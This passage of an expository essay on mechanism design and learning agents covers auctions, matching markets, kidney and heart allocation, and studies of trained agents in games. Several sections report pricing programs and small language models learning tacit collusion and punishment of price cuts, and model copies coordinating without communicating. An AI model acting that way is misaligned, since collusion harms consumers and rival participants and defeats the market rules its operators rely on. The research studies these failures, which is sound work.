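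The method needs records of human play, and it preserves bad human habits along with good ones. For example, an agent anchored to the bids in the FCC's 1996–97 auction could learn to put market numbers in the last three digits of its own bids.

### Training with varied partners

Another method is to train an agent with many different partners instead of copies of itself. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested this in a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

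1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start. Save each one at the beginning, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
2. Freeze all 96 saved versions and train a new agent with them as partners.

The separately trained agents develop different conventions, such as which way to go around each other, and their earlier versions stand in for less skilled people. Because these partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them.

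Training with the earlier versions made a large difference. With a model of human play as its partner, the new agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 if the agent had trained with only the finished versions. With a partner that acted at random, the team delivered 8.6 soups per game, compared with 1.0.

In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play or with an imitation of human players, and people preferred it as a partner. The comparison with imitation may be a little unfair, because the researchers had only 25 recorded human games and used half of them to build the training partner.

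An agent trained with varied partners may still fail in an unfamiliar place. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, showed this in a game with two goals, where two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same goal and stay there. Agents trained with varied partners failed when the goals moved to new locations. Agents trained by self-play with many goal locations coped with new ones but did worse with new partners. When locations and partners were both new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with variety in both.

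The combined method also trains the agent to predict what will happen next, which depends partly on what its partner will do. In one kitchen, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but in another pot if the partner was less trained, to make sure that at least one soup got finished. When 73 people played with agents trained by six methods, the combined method earned the highest scores and the best ratings for adapting to them.

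Zhang and colleagues note that the variety of partners and environments limits the method, and Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game may need an unrealistic number of partners. Training partners can also teach an agent bad habits. Gran Turismo Sophy, for example, became too aggressive after training only against the game's built-in drivers.

### Penalties for strategic harm

Penalties can also target particular harms. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, train language models to maximize

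*u* − *λₑ* × *e* − *λ꜀* × *c* − *λₓ* × *x*.

The first term, *u*, is the average payoff against ordinary training opponents. The others are:

- **Exploitability, *e***: how much more adversarial opponents earn against the agent than they would in fair play, on average.
- **Collusion risk, *c***: how often the agent joins in harmful coordination with a partner that invites it, such as one that always bids low in an auction.
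- **External harm, *x***: the cost to others or to the group, such as an auction item going to the wrong bidder or a negotiation breaking down.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. If an agent always cooperates, an opponent that always defects earns 2 more than the fair payoff of 3, so *e* is 2. The weight *λₑ* is 2.4 in this game, so the penalty is 4.8, which is more than the agent can earn by cooperating with a friendly partner.

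The researchers used two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B. They first trained the models to imitate scripted strategies, then trained them on the objective. The table shows how much more adversarial opponents earned than the agent, before any of this training and in the best saved version afterwards:

| Game | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated prisoner's dilemma** | No change | 5.00 to 1.25 |
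| **Repeated auction** | 0.15 to 0.02 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| **Negotiation over one issue** | 0 to 2.00 | 1.50 to 0 |
| **Negotiation over several issues** | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.78 to 2.03 |
| **Three-card poker** | 0.21 to 0 | 0.71 to 0 |

Exploitability fell in five of the ten cases and rose in four. The full objective, which also counts payoff and the other harms, improved in more cases. In the negotiation over several issues, for example, Gemma's payoff rose from 6.04 to 10.93, and its objective score rose from −0.32 to 2.19.

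In that negotiation, imitation had taught Gemma to concede on every item, which raised its exploitability from 0.06 to 6.03. The later training almost undid this. In poker, Qwen's exploitability reached zero partway through training but ended at 0.85, so a designer who used the final version would have had a more exploitable model than the original.

It is unclear how much the penalties contributed. The training algorithm compares several attempts at a game and reinforces those that score above average. If two attempts earn 3 and 1 and both receive a penalty of 2, they score 1 and −1. Each is still 1 away from the average, so the penalty doesn't change what the model learns. Arumugam and colleagues recognize this problem and describe measuring exploitability separately for each attempt. But their printed algorithm subtracts the same penalty from every attempt in a group, so the penalty would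 cancel out. They also report no comparison with the same training on payoff alone.

### Changing the game or changing the player

Supporters of the first view can reply that a penalty in the objective is just another rule. An agent that maximizes its payoff minus a penalty is playing a new game, and it can exploit any gap between the penalty and the harm the designer wants to prevent.

The penalties above leave such gaps. In poker, the adversaries were two scripted strategies, one of which always bet. A score of zero means these strategies gained nothing on average, but another opponent might still gain something. An agent that learns not to collude with a partner that always bids low might still collude by taking turns to win. In the auction, Gemma reached zero exploitability after the imitation stage by bidding too cautiously.

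The penalty for departing from human play has the same weakness, since it does little to discourage harmful moves that people often make. Bakhtin and colleagues analyze the penalized payoffs as a new game and prove that their planning method is a form of no-regret learning in that game, meaning that its average payoff approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. If the game has two players and one's gain is the other's loss, the method also converges to the new game's only equilibrium.

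The reply is therefore right about penalties, but a trainer can still do things that an auctioneer, who sees only the bids participants make, can't. A trainer can also see the probability that the agent gave to each of the moves it didn't make, and can penalize a tendency before the agent acts on it.

Changing an agent's partners is further from changing the rules, because it leaves every action and payoff unchanged. It makes the most difference where the best action depends on what others do. In Vickrey's auction, an honest bid is best against any rivals, so a bidder that has learned to bid honestly doesn't need to adapt to new ones. In the corridor, the robot's training partners determine which side it learns to keep to. The fourth view is therefore most useful where the designer can't find strategy-proof rules.

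A market's rules apply to every participant, including agents that someone else built, but only inside that market. Training affects only the developer's own agents, though they may take what they learned into other settings. Developers who train a model's general character hope it will carry over in the same way. A marketplace open to anyone's agents has to rely mainly on its rules, because its operator can't retrain the agents that join.

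## Do learning agents settle on the behavior that the rules make best?

The first view relies on participants finding the behavior that the rules make best for them. A proof can show that honesty is best, but people may misunderstand the rules, and a trial-and-error agent learns only from the rewards its own actions have earned.

### Misreporting by people

Israel's graduate programs in psychology adopted a version of deferred acceptance in 2014. Applicants propose, so the rule is strategy-proof for them. Some programs offer both funded and unfunded places, which applicants rank separately. Funding is prestigious and comes with no conditions, so hardly anyone could really prefer the unfunded place.

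Many applicants nevertheless reported that they preferred an unfunded place to a funded one at the same program. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, examined 704 lists from the first two years that included an unfunded place at a program offering both funded and unfunded places. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The organizers had told applicants in many ways that honesty was their best strategy.

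Other kinds of misreporting, such as leaving out a favorite program, can't be detected from the lists, so the true rate may be higher. Applicants whom no program would accept were twice as likely to make the detectable mistake. They may have thought that asking for funding would hurt their chances of admission, much as listing a popular school could hurt a child's chances under Boston's old rule.

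Laboratory data support the link between misreporting and weak prospects. Hassidim and colleagues estimate that, in a game where people ranked cash prizes, the same person was about three times as likely to misreport after learning they would probably choose late rather than early. Misreporting was associated with a loss of about a third of average earnings.

Misreporting also occurs in the American doctors' match. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) surveyed 579 students at 23 medical schools, 14 years after the match adopted its applicant-proposing rule. The students answered after submitting their lists but before learning the results. About 17% said their list was not their true order of preference, but only 5% said they had chosen it strategically. Most of the others in that 17% mentioned family or location, so their lists may have honestly reflected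 what they wanted overall. The 5% is therefore the better estimate of how many misunderstood the rule, although students who answer a voluntary survey may not be typical.

Misreporting is more common in laboratories, where people have less time and no advisers. In an early experiment with deferred acceptance, about 30% of the people who played applicants misreported their preferences. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017) reviews evidence from several countries and finds that misreporting is more common among people with lower cognitive ability and people who expect strong competition.

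Most people seem to follow the incentives. Boston's superintendent favored a strategy-proof rule because it would protect families who were bad at strategy, but the Israeli evidence suggests that weaker applicants are the most likely to hurt their own chances under such a rule.

### Making the best choice obvious

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, argues that some strategy-proof rules are much easier to understand than others. One of the easier ones is an auction in which a clock shows a rising price, bidders drop out when they like, and the last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. If everyone plays well, the result is the same as in Vickrey's auction.

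Suppose a bidder values the item at 0.7 and the clock shows 0.5. Leaving now earns nothing, while staying until 0.7 may earn something and can't lead to a loss. Once the price passes 0.7, staying can't earn anything and may lead to a loss. The bidder can work this out without predicting what the others will do.

In the sealed-bid version, a bid of 0.8 might win at a price of 0.1 and earn 0.6, while an honest bid of 0.7 might lose and earn nothing. The bidder can see that 0.7 is still the better bid only by comparing the two against each possible rival bid.

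Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the first point where any other strategy would depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst of keeping to it. Rules are obviously strategy-proof if every participant has such a strategy. Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that people can recognize as best if they know the possible results of each choice but can't compare choices case by case.

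The experiment put 144 people in groups of four and used three pairs of games. Both games in a pair produce the same outcomes if everyone plays well, but only one is obviously strategy-proof. One pair compared a clock auction with a sealed-bid auction. Another added an unfamiliar rule to both auctions, in case people did better with the clock because they were used to it. In the third, people either submitted a ranked list of prizes or took turns picking one. In all three pairs, people played the best strategy significantly more often in the obviously strategy-proof game, and the gap remained after five rounds with feedback.

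Obviously strategy-proof rules don't exist for every goal. Li proves that none can produce the results of top trading cycles with three or more participants. Other economists have proved the same of deferred acceptance for some school priorities, so a city can't always replace its lists with such a rule and get the same assignments.

Obviousness also explains only part of the clock's success. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses an experiment in which bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock auction carry them out. They couldn't act while the clock ran, so this auction was no more obvious in Li's sense than an ordinary sealed-bid one. Yet it closed about half of the gap in errors between ordinary sealed bids and a live clock that showed rivals leaving. A designer can therefore get some of the clock's benefit by changing only how bidders see the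 result.

### Pricing programs that punish price cuts

Q-learning is one of the simplest ways for a program to learn by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimate of how much each action will earn in the long run. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (reward + *γ* × highest estimate in the table).

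The learning rate *α* sets how fast old experience fades, and *γ* is the discount factor.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues let two such programs set prices for competing firms. Each program could see the previous period's prices, so it could learn to respond to its rival. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a firm that cut its price, although nobody had told them to cooperate.

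Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the experiment. The programs' profits were 86% of the way from the competitive level to the level a monopoly would earn. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded a period later with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first ended up worse off. This is collusion even in the strict economic sense. Researchers still disagree about how much of this behavior is strategy and how much is an accident of the way these programs learn. Pricing agents based on neural networks have settled on prices closer to the competitive level.

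Like bidders who take turns winning, firms that compete repeatedly can sustain high prices in equilibrium by punishing price cuts. The programs in this case learned what was best for them. A designer who expected competitive prices would have mistakenly analyzed a game in which the firms compete only once.

### Learning to bid in two auctions

Programs can also end up bidding low without punishing each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) let two Q-learning programs bid against each other a million times for an item worth 1 to each. The programs could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They did not keep track of past bids, so they could not learn to punish.

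In a single auction, bidding 0.95 is an equilibrium under both pay-your-bid and second-price rules. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) notes that bids of 0.90 each are also an equilibrium under pay-your-bid rules. Over 1,000 runs, the second-price auction ended with bids of 0.95, but the pay-your-bid auction brought the seller only 0.24 on average.

Suppose both programs bid 0.20 under pay-your-bid rules. Each wins half the time, for an average profit of 0.40. One then tries 0.25, wins every time and earns 0.75. The other earns nothing, so it tries other bids until it also reaches 0.25. Each then earns 0.375 on average. Their tables still list a higher value for 0.20 than for 0.25, so both gradually return to 0.20.

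The first-price rule also gives programs a reason to lower high bids. If one program bids 0.60 while the other is trying 0.20, the first can raise its profit from 0.40 to 0.75 by cutting its bid to 0.25. Under second-price rules, it pays 0.20 with either bid, so the cut wouldn't raise its profit.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested whether the second-price auction does better because it has a bid that is best whatever the rival does. They removed this property, called strategy-proofness, by making the winner pay a mixture of the two bids. The programs still became fully competitive as long as the price depended mostly on the losing bid, but low bids became more common as the winner's own bid gained weight. Strategy-proofness was therefore not necessary for competition, and the programs responded to how strongly the payment rule rewarded lower bids.

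### Telling losers what would have won

Banchio and Skrzypacz then changed only the information the programs received in the pay-your-bid auction. After each sale, the programs learned the lowest bid that would have won and used it to update their estimates for all 19 bids. A program whose rival bids 0.25 can now calculate that 0.20 would have earned nothing, so it lowers its high estimate for 0.20. Bids rose close to the competitive level. Google started giving buyers this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions from second-price to pay-your-bid rules.

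The FCC had instead withheld information, hiding bidders' identities to prevent retaliation. The two fixes suit different participants. These programs kept no record of their rivals, so they couldn't have used the extra information to punish anyone, but phone companies or programs like Calvano's could.

Such information can also help in Vickrey's auction, where bidding one's true value is best but small deviations reduce profit very little. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, a bid that differs from the bidder's true value by *d* lowers average profit by *d*²/2. For a bidder with a value of 0.7, bidding 0.6 reduces average profit from 0.245 to 0.24. A learner that sees only its own profits would need to try each bid in about 18,000 auctions before this difference reached two standard errors. If it also saw the highest rival bid after every auction, it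 could compare the two bids on the same auctions and would need only about 50.

The size of the gap between the two auction formats depends on the learners. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's main setup, the programs start with very high estimates of what each bid will earn, so they try every bid. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* finds that the low bids depend on these starting values, and that a Q-learning program bids significantly higher when its rival uses a different algorithm.

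*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) finds that, in its setup, second-price and pay-your-bid auctions earn almost the same revenue when the bidders are Q-learning programs. Second-price auctions earned more with learners that adjust their bids to the situation, and pay-your-bid auctions earned more with programs that pace their spending. A designer therefore needs to know which algorithms will bid in order to choose the format that raises more money.

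### What no-regret learning guarantees

One might hope for a learning method that works whatever the others do. No-regret learning comes with such a guarantee. A learner's average regret after *T* rounds is

(the most that any single fixed action would have earned − what the learner earned) ÷ *T*.

A no-regret algorithm keeps an agent's average regret from staying above zero in the long run, even against opponents that are also learning. When both players use one in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, their average play approaches an equilibrium. In other games, Garrido-Merchán explains, self-play between such learners leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker guarantee under which no player would have done better by committing in advance to one action for every round.

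The example of the two robots in the corridor shows how weak this can be. Each robot earns 1 if they pass without bumping. Suppose each can keep left, keep right, or keep right while moving slowly, which lowers its reward by 0.2. Moving slowly never helps, so keeping right at normal speed always earns 0.2 more than keeping right slowly.

Now suppose both robots keep left on odd days and keep right slowly on even days. Each earns 1 on odd days and 0.8 on even days, an average of 0.9. If one robot had kept left every day, it would have bumped into the other on even days and averaged 0.5. Keeping right every day would also have averaged 0.5, and keeping right slowly every day would have averaged 0.3. Neither robot has any regret, yet on every even day both keep right slowly, which always earns less than keeping right without slowing down.

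Many no-regret algorithms would eventually drop the slow option. They keep a running total of what each action would have earned, and the total for keeping right at normal speed would grow by 0.2 more each day than the total for the slow option. These totals don't separate two actions that earn the same. In Vickrey's auction, a bidder with a value of 0.7 whose rival never bids above 0.3 earns as much by bidding 0.9 as by bidding its true value. It could settle on 0.9 without regret, then lose money when a new rival bids 0.8.

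A better algorithm cannot remove the problem completely. Garrido-Merchán cites theorems showing that no method can guarantee convergence to an equilibrium in every game if each learner adapts using only its own payoffs.

Even when learners reach an equilibrium, it may not be the one the designer wanted. Suppose two agents earn 4 each if both join a project, an agent that joins alone earns 0, and staying out always earns 3. Both joining and both staying out are equilibria. But joining is the better choice only if the other agent joins more than three quarters of the time, which is unlikely early in training, when both are choosing actions at random. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learners tend to select the less risky equilibrium, here staying out, even if everyone would earn more in the other.

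### Language models in auctions

A language model may have already learned a good strategy from its training text. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) compares models with people in second-price auctions. By its measure, people's bids deviate from honest bids by 9.3% with sealed bids, 5.8% with a clock that hides when rivals drop out, and 3.5% with a clock that shows it. The deviations of large models without step-by-step reasoning generally followed the same order.

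With sealed bids, GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, deviated by only 1.4%, while Llama-3-8B, a small model, deviated by 53%. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) likewise reports that honesty under strategy-proof rules depends on the model. In the clock auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy but never completed the long series of decisions to stay or leave, so the format that was easiest for people was impractical for this model.

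### Training language models to set prices

We can't predict what a model will learn from reward in a market just by knowing the best strategy for a textbook auction. Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices in the same two-firm game that Calvano and colleagues used, then tested whether the models would punish a rival for undercutting them.

We can't answer this from high prices alone, because firms may charge them out of habit or confusion. The researchers therefore copied a running market and forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period. The copy and the original used the same random draws, so any later difference between them came from the cut. If both firms had been charging 1.81 and one was forced down to 1.63, a rival that matched the cut would charge 1.63 in the next period of the copy and 1.81 in the original.

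A firm that maximizes only its current profit still lowers its price when its rival does, by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than this and makes the original cut unprofitable. To check their test, they told a language model to punish price cuts, and the test detected the punishment.

The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, it charged far more than even a monopoly would and earned about an eighth of the competitive profit. The researchers trained copies of it against three kinds of rival, then paired each trained model with itself:

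| Rival in training | Price when paired with itself | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Its own copy** | About competitive | None | No clear gain or loss |
| **One that copies the agent's last price** | Twice the cost | None | Yes |
| **One that often undercuts** | Twice the cost in most runs | Usually matches it | No, in four of nine runs |

In self-play, the model learned to charge its cost plus half a unit of money, very close to the equilibrium markup of 0.47. But it did not respond to its rival at all, and it still added half a unit when the researchers multiplied all money amounts by ten. A designer who looked only at the price would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to compete. Copies of the model never systematically undercut one another, so nothing in training had taught it to respond to its rival's price.

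A similar habit looked like collusion in a different market, where informed traders earn more as a group if they trade less. The model learned to order exactly the number that the prompt gave as the asset's value. In one setting, this earned profits as high as a cartel's, but the model ordered the same way when it was the only trader and had no one to collude with.

The second kind of rival in the table always charged whatever the agent had charged in the previous period. When the agent cut its price, the rival matched the cut one period later, and the agent learned to keep prices high. It never met a rival that cut first, so it never learned to respond to one. In all three runs, two copies of the agent charged high prices, though either could have profited by undercutting the other.

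The third kind of rival cut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of all periods. A price war, with prices well below the competitive level, would have stopped this cheating for ten periods, but the agent learned to match the cuts instead. When the agent played against a copy of itself, matching worked as a punishment, although nothing in training had rewarded punishment as such.

This enforcement was weak. Seven of the nine runs ended with high prices between copies, but a 10% price cut clearly lost money in only four of those seven, and in two of the four only by a narrow margin. In the remaining two of the nine runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. When Tran and Yu varied the size of the cut, cuts of up to 5% were profitable even if the rival matched them, but cuts of 20% were not. With only nine runs, the true share of runs that enforce high prices could be anywhere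 from 14% to 79%.

### A profitable strategy that training missed

The price war would have earned the agent more than matching did. If the agent started it early in an episode, it would have gained about one extra period of competitive profit. But no language model learned this strategy without help.

The models didn't learn to respond to price cuts with a price war because they hardly ever tried it. In each run, the agent responded to about 40,000 price cuts, and only 5 to 23 of those responses were price wars. Training only compares the attempts within a group of eight, so it can't reinforce a strategy that is missing from the group. Matching a cut is easier to discover because the rival's last price is in the prompt and the model only has to copy it.

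Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs when they had 30 times as much experience as the language models. With the same amount of experience, they learned it in only one of 50 runs.

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the agent's responses with a price war and trained it as though it had chosen the war itself. The agent learned the strategy in all four runs and used it in 30% to 58% of its own responses. In three of the runs, it started price wars only in situations like those where the researchers had forced one, such as after a cut from the monopoly price. When copies of the agent met at their usual price of twice the cost, they went back to matching.

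These models were small and trained only briefly, and larger ones might explore more. However, untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters tried the war no more often than the models in training did. A designer can't assume that an exploit is unprofitable just because trained agents don't use it, since they may never have tried it.

Models can also describe a strategy without using it. Several open models wrote about retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. By contrast, GPT-5.2, which the researchers prompted but did not train for the game, mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did match price cuts.

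### Five mechanisms described to language models

Tran and Yu changed the training partner under fixed rules, whereas *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the rules in the prompt and involved no training. It contains 1,535 scenarios about dangers from AI, each with the structure of a simple two-player game. One is a prisoner's dilemma in which two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons.

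Without any added mechanism, two copies of the same model both cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, although each player always does better by defecting. The figure was 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time. A designer can't predict what such models will do from the payoffs alone, because the description of the game also affects their choices.

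The researchers then added one of five mechanisms to the scenarios and tested six models. Before the mechanisms were added, the models chose the equilibrium action 44% of the time and the action best for the two players together 62% of the time.

| Mechanism | What the prompt describes | Change in equilibrium play (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages** | Players exchange promises that don't bind them | +8 |
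| **Contracts** | Players bind themselves to certain actions | +10 |
| **Payments** | Money changes hands depending on what players do | −5 |
| **Penalties** | A player that breaks an agreement pays a penalty | −2 |
| **Mediator** | A trusted third party privately recommends an action to each player | −2 |

All five increased the share of actions that were best for both players together, by between 3 percentage points (contracts) and 31 (the mediator). A fall in equilibrium play may be the intended result. Payments and penalties are meant to make cooperation more rewarding, and in a prisoner's dilemma that means moving players away from the original equilibrium.

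Contracts and messages backfired in Chicken, a game in which each player wants to hold firm but the worst outcome is a crash, which happens when both do. The share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Models often held firm after reading that the other side would give way. This is the best response to a player who gives way, but two models that reason like this will crash.

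The mechanisms were described only in text, and no model played long enough to learn whether a penalty was real. The results therefore show how models interpret a rule when they first read it. Agents that received the payments and penalties over thousands of games might behave quite differently.

Copies of one model may also coordinate without communicating. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told models that the other player was running the same model, then had them play once without exchanging messages. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven kinds of game. Several smaller models did very badly in games where the two players had to choose different actions, because both copies tended to choose the same one. An auctioneer could therefore be wrong to assume that copies of one model bid independently, even if they cannot exchange messages.

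### Which rules depend least on learning

Rules that remove an action are the safest because they work even if the agents learn nothing. Examples are a cap on what a model may do and the filter that keeps broken programs out of training.

Strategy-proof rules come next, if mistakes reduce the agents' rewards enough to affect learning. Trainers can help by telling agents what their other actions would have earned. In Vickrey's auction, they can also add a bidder that bids at random between 0 and 1. Every dishonest bid then earns less on average than an honest one, even if the other bidders always bid low. The way the rules are presented also matters for people and for language models that reason about the rules before acting, so the designer has to test the presentation on the intended participants.

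Rules that make good behavior only an equilibrium need much more testing. These include pay-your-bid auctions, peer scoring and the rewards that cancel two agents' biases. Whether agents reach the intended equilibrium can depend on their algorithm, starting estimates and training partners. Agents that have learned to collude may keep colluding even after a repair removes the reward for it.

Reaching the intended outcome in training is not enough evidence that such a rule works. Trainers can also test the rule by copying the environment and forcing one agent to deviate, as Tran and Yu did. If that agent earns more reward by deviating, the agents were not in equilibrium, and an agent that explores more may eventually find the same deviation.

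## Do repairs hold when agents can act outside the designer's model?

The second view depends on each repair leaving fewer exploits than before. That didn't always happen in the markets described earlier. Spectrum bidders kept signaling after the FCC removed the spare digits from their bids, and hospitals that could no longer hire students early began demanding immediate answers. In both cases, participants had another option that the repair didn't cover.

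### Bidding under two names

Under the VCG mechanism, each winner pays the amount that the other bidders lose because of its participation. The proof that bidding honestly is each bidder's best strategy assumes that each bidder takes part only once. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) drops this assumption because anyone can enter an internet auction twice by using a second email address.

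In their example, bidder 1 values items A and B at 7 each and the pair at 14. Bidder 2 wants only the pair, which is worth 12 to it. Under its own name, bidder 1 wins both items and pays 12. It can do better by registering twice:

| | A alone | B alone | Both | Wins | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1, first name** | 7 | 0 | 7 | A | 5 |
| **Bidder 1, second name** | 0 | 7 | 7 | B | 5 |
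| **Bidder 2** | 0 | 0 | 12 | Nothing | 0 |

Without the bid under the first name, the other bidders could have had a total value of 12. With it, they get 7, so bidder 1 pays the difference of 5 under that name. Bidder 1 also pays 5 under the second name, so it gets both items for 10 instead of 12.

A different payment rule can't solve this. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of this kind can make honest bidding under one name always best and also always give the items to the bidders who value them most. The same numbers show why:

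1. Suppose the two names belong to separate people. If the first valued A at only 5.01, the two should still win, because 5.01 + 7 is more than 12. The first person can't have to pay more than 5.01, or honest bidding would lead to a loss. Someone who values A at 7 could claim 5.01, so they can't have to pay more either.
2. The same is true of the second person, so two names never pay more than 10.02 in total. A single bidder with values of 7, 7 and 14 must get the pair for no more than this, or it would use two names.
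3. Now take a bidder who values the items at 5.5 each and the pair at 11. It should lose to bidder 2. But if it claims values of 7, 7 and 14, it gets the pair for at most 10.02 and makes a profit.

Protecting an auction against false names may mean giving up much of the possible total value. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, no auction of *m* items with this protection can guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the highest possible total value. With nine items, the limit is one fifth.

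False names can also raise what a bidder pays. If the rival wanted only one item, no matter which, and valued it at 6, bidder 1 would pay 6 for the pair under one name but 12 under two, 6 for each item. Yokoo and colleagues prove that bidders can't gain from using false names in VCG when the items are substitutes for every bidder, the same condition that prevents VCG's other problems.

A trainer decides how many agents take part, so it can prevent any of them from entering under a second name. This is harder for the operator of an open marketplace, where anyone can run several copies of an AI agent.

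### Kidney pairs that hospitals keep to themselves

Some kidney patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but isn't compatible with them. In a kidney exchange, two or more of these patient-donor pairs swap donors. National platforms can find more swaps than a single hospital can, but *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) found that American hospitals arrange most of these transplants themselves.

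Suppose a hospital has two easy-to-match patient-donor pairs that can swap kidneys with each other. Many hard-to-match pairs are waiting elsewhere, and each of the hospital's pairs could swap with one of them. An internal swap leads to two transplants, while using the platform leads to four. The hospital's own patients get two kidneys either way, so it has no reason to submit its pairs. A matching algorithm can be strategy-proof for the patients submitted to it and still lose the two extra transplants, because the hospital can arrange the internal swap before the algorithm runs.

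Agarwal and colleagues propose a points system. A hospital earns points for submitting a pair, based on how many more transplants the pair makes possible, and spends points when its patients receive kidneys. In the example, each easy pair adds two transplants and earns two points. The hospital spends one on the pair's own patient and has one left for a harder-to-match patient. The platform can run this system without knowing which pairs a hospital is hiding, whereas it would need to know that to punish hospitals for withholding pairs.

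Hospitals may have innocent reasons for keeping pairs to themselves. Their own patients still get kidneys, and taking part in a national exchange has costs. Agarwal and colleagues also find that hospitals consider only part of the benefit to patients, a problem that better rewards from the platform wouldn't fully correct. Using a model, they estimate that fixing both this problem and the platform's rewards would increase the number of transplants by 30% to 63%. The World Economic Forum (2019) reported that the second-largest platform had approved a new method by Agarwal and colleagues. There were about 800 transplants a year at the time, and it was too early to measure the method's effect.

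### Heart transplants and balloon pumps

In October 2018, the American transplant network introduced a more detailed ranking of adults waiting for a heart. It was meant to reflect patients' risk of dying while they waited, but it relied heavily on the treatment they were receiving. A patient with a balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart circulate blood, could qualify for Status 2, the second most urgent of six levels.

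Doctors choose the treatment, so they can affect a patient's ranking. According to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, the use of balloon pumps to support patients until a transplant rose by more than 300%. *The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy* compared 1,567 patients listed under the new rules with 1,606 listed earlier, whom the researchers reclassified by the new criteria. The share of patients in Status 2 under the new rules was 14 percentage points higher than expected.

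The best evidence that the rules caused the change comes from hospitals that don't perform transplants. CTSNet's *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* summarizes a study of patients whose hearts could not pump enough blood. The use of mechanical support rose from 25% to 43% at transplant centers but did not change at other hospitals. If doctors had simply come to think better of the devices, use should have risen at both kinds of hospital.

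Doctors may also have innocent reasons for choosing balloon pumps. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* mentions that the pumps are easy to use and that doctors consider them sustainable. Some placements let patients walk and exercise while they wait. A temporary device also makes more sense if the new rules shorten the wait. A doctor could therefore choose a pump because of the rules and still be acting in the patient's interest, although another patient may then wait longer.

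The new ranking seems to have helped some patients. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* reports that deaths among the most urgent patients fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years. Some of this fall may have come from less sick patients entering the urgent levels, which lowers the death rate there even if no patient's own risk falls.

The network then had to revise this repair. OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023) found that balloon pumps accounted for nearly 45% of additions to Status 2, and proposed stricter requirements for qualifying with a device. Doctors can also request exceptions to the criteria, and the share of patients listed this way had already risen by 12 percentage points after 2018. Stricter device requirements could increase that share further.

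### Electricity bids in California

California's grid operator buys electricity in one auction a day ahead and another in real time. Plants usually receive the market price. If a scheduled plant would earn less than it bid, the operator pays the difference so that the plant doesn't lose money.

JPMorgan's energy unit controlled old gas plants that usually cost more to run than the market would pay. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the federal energy regulator's settlement with the firm, describes how it made them profitable. For one plant, the firm asked $8,199 an hour for the first 91 megawatts. This was about $90 per megawatt-hour, twice the estimated cost and the most the rules allowed. For the next 134 megawatts, it bid −$30, offering to pay the operator to take the power. At full output, the average price was

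(8,199 − 134 × 30) ÷ 225 = about $19,

which looked cheap next to a market price of $30 to $35. Once the operator had scheduled the plant, the firm bought back the cheap part in the real-time market. The plant then ran at its lowest level and collected the high price for it. On September 22, 2010, one plant lost $34,605 at market prices but received $159,987 to cover its bid, for a profit of $125,382 before fixed costs.

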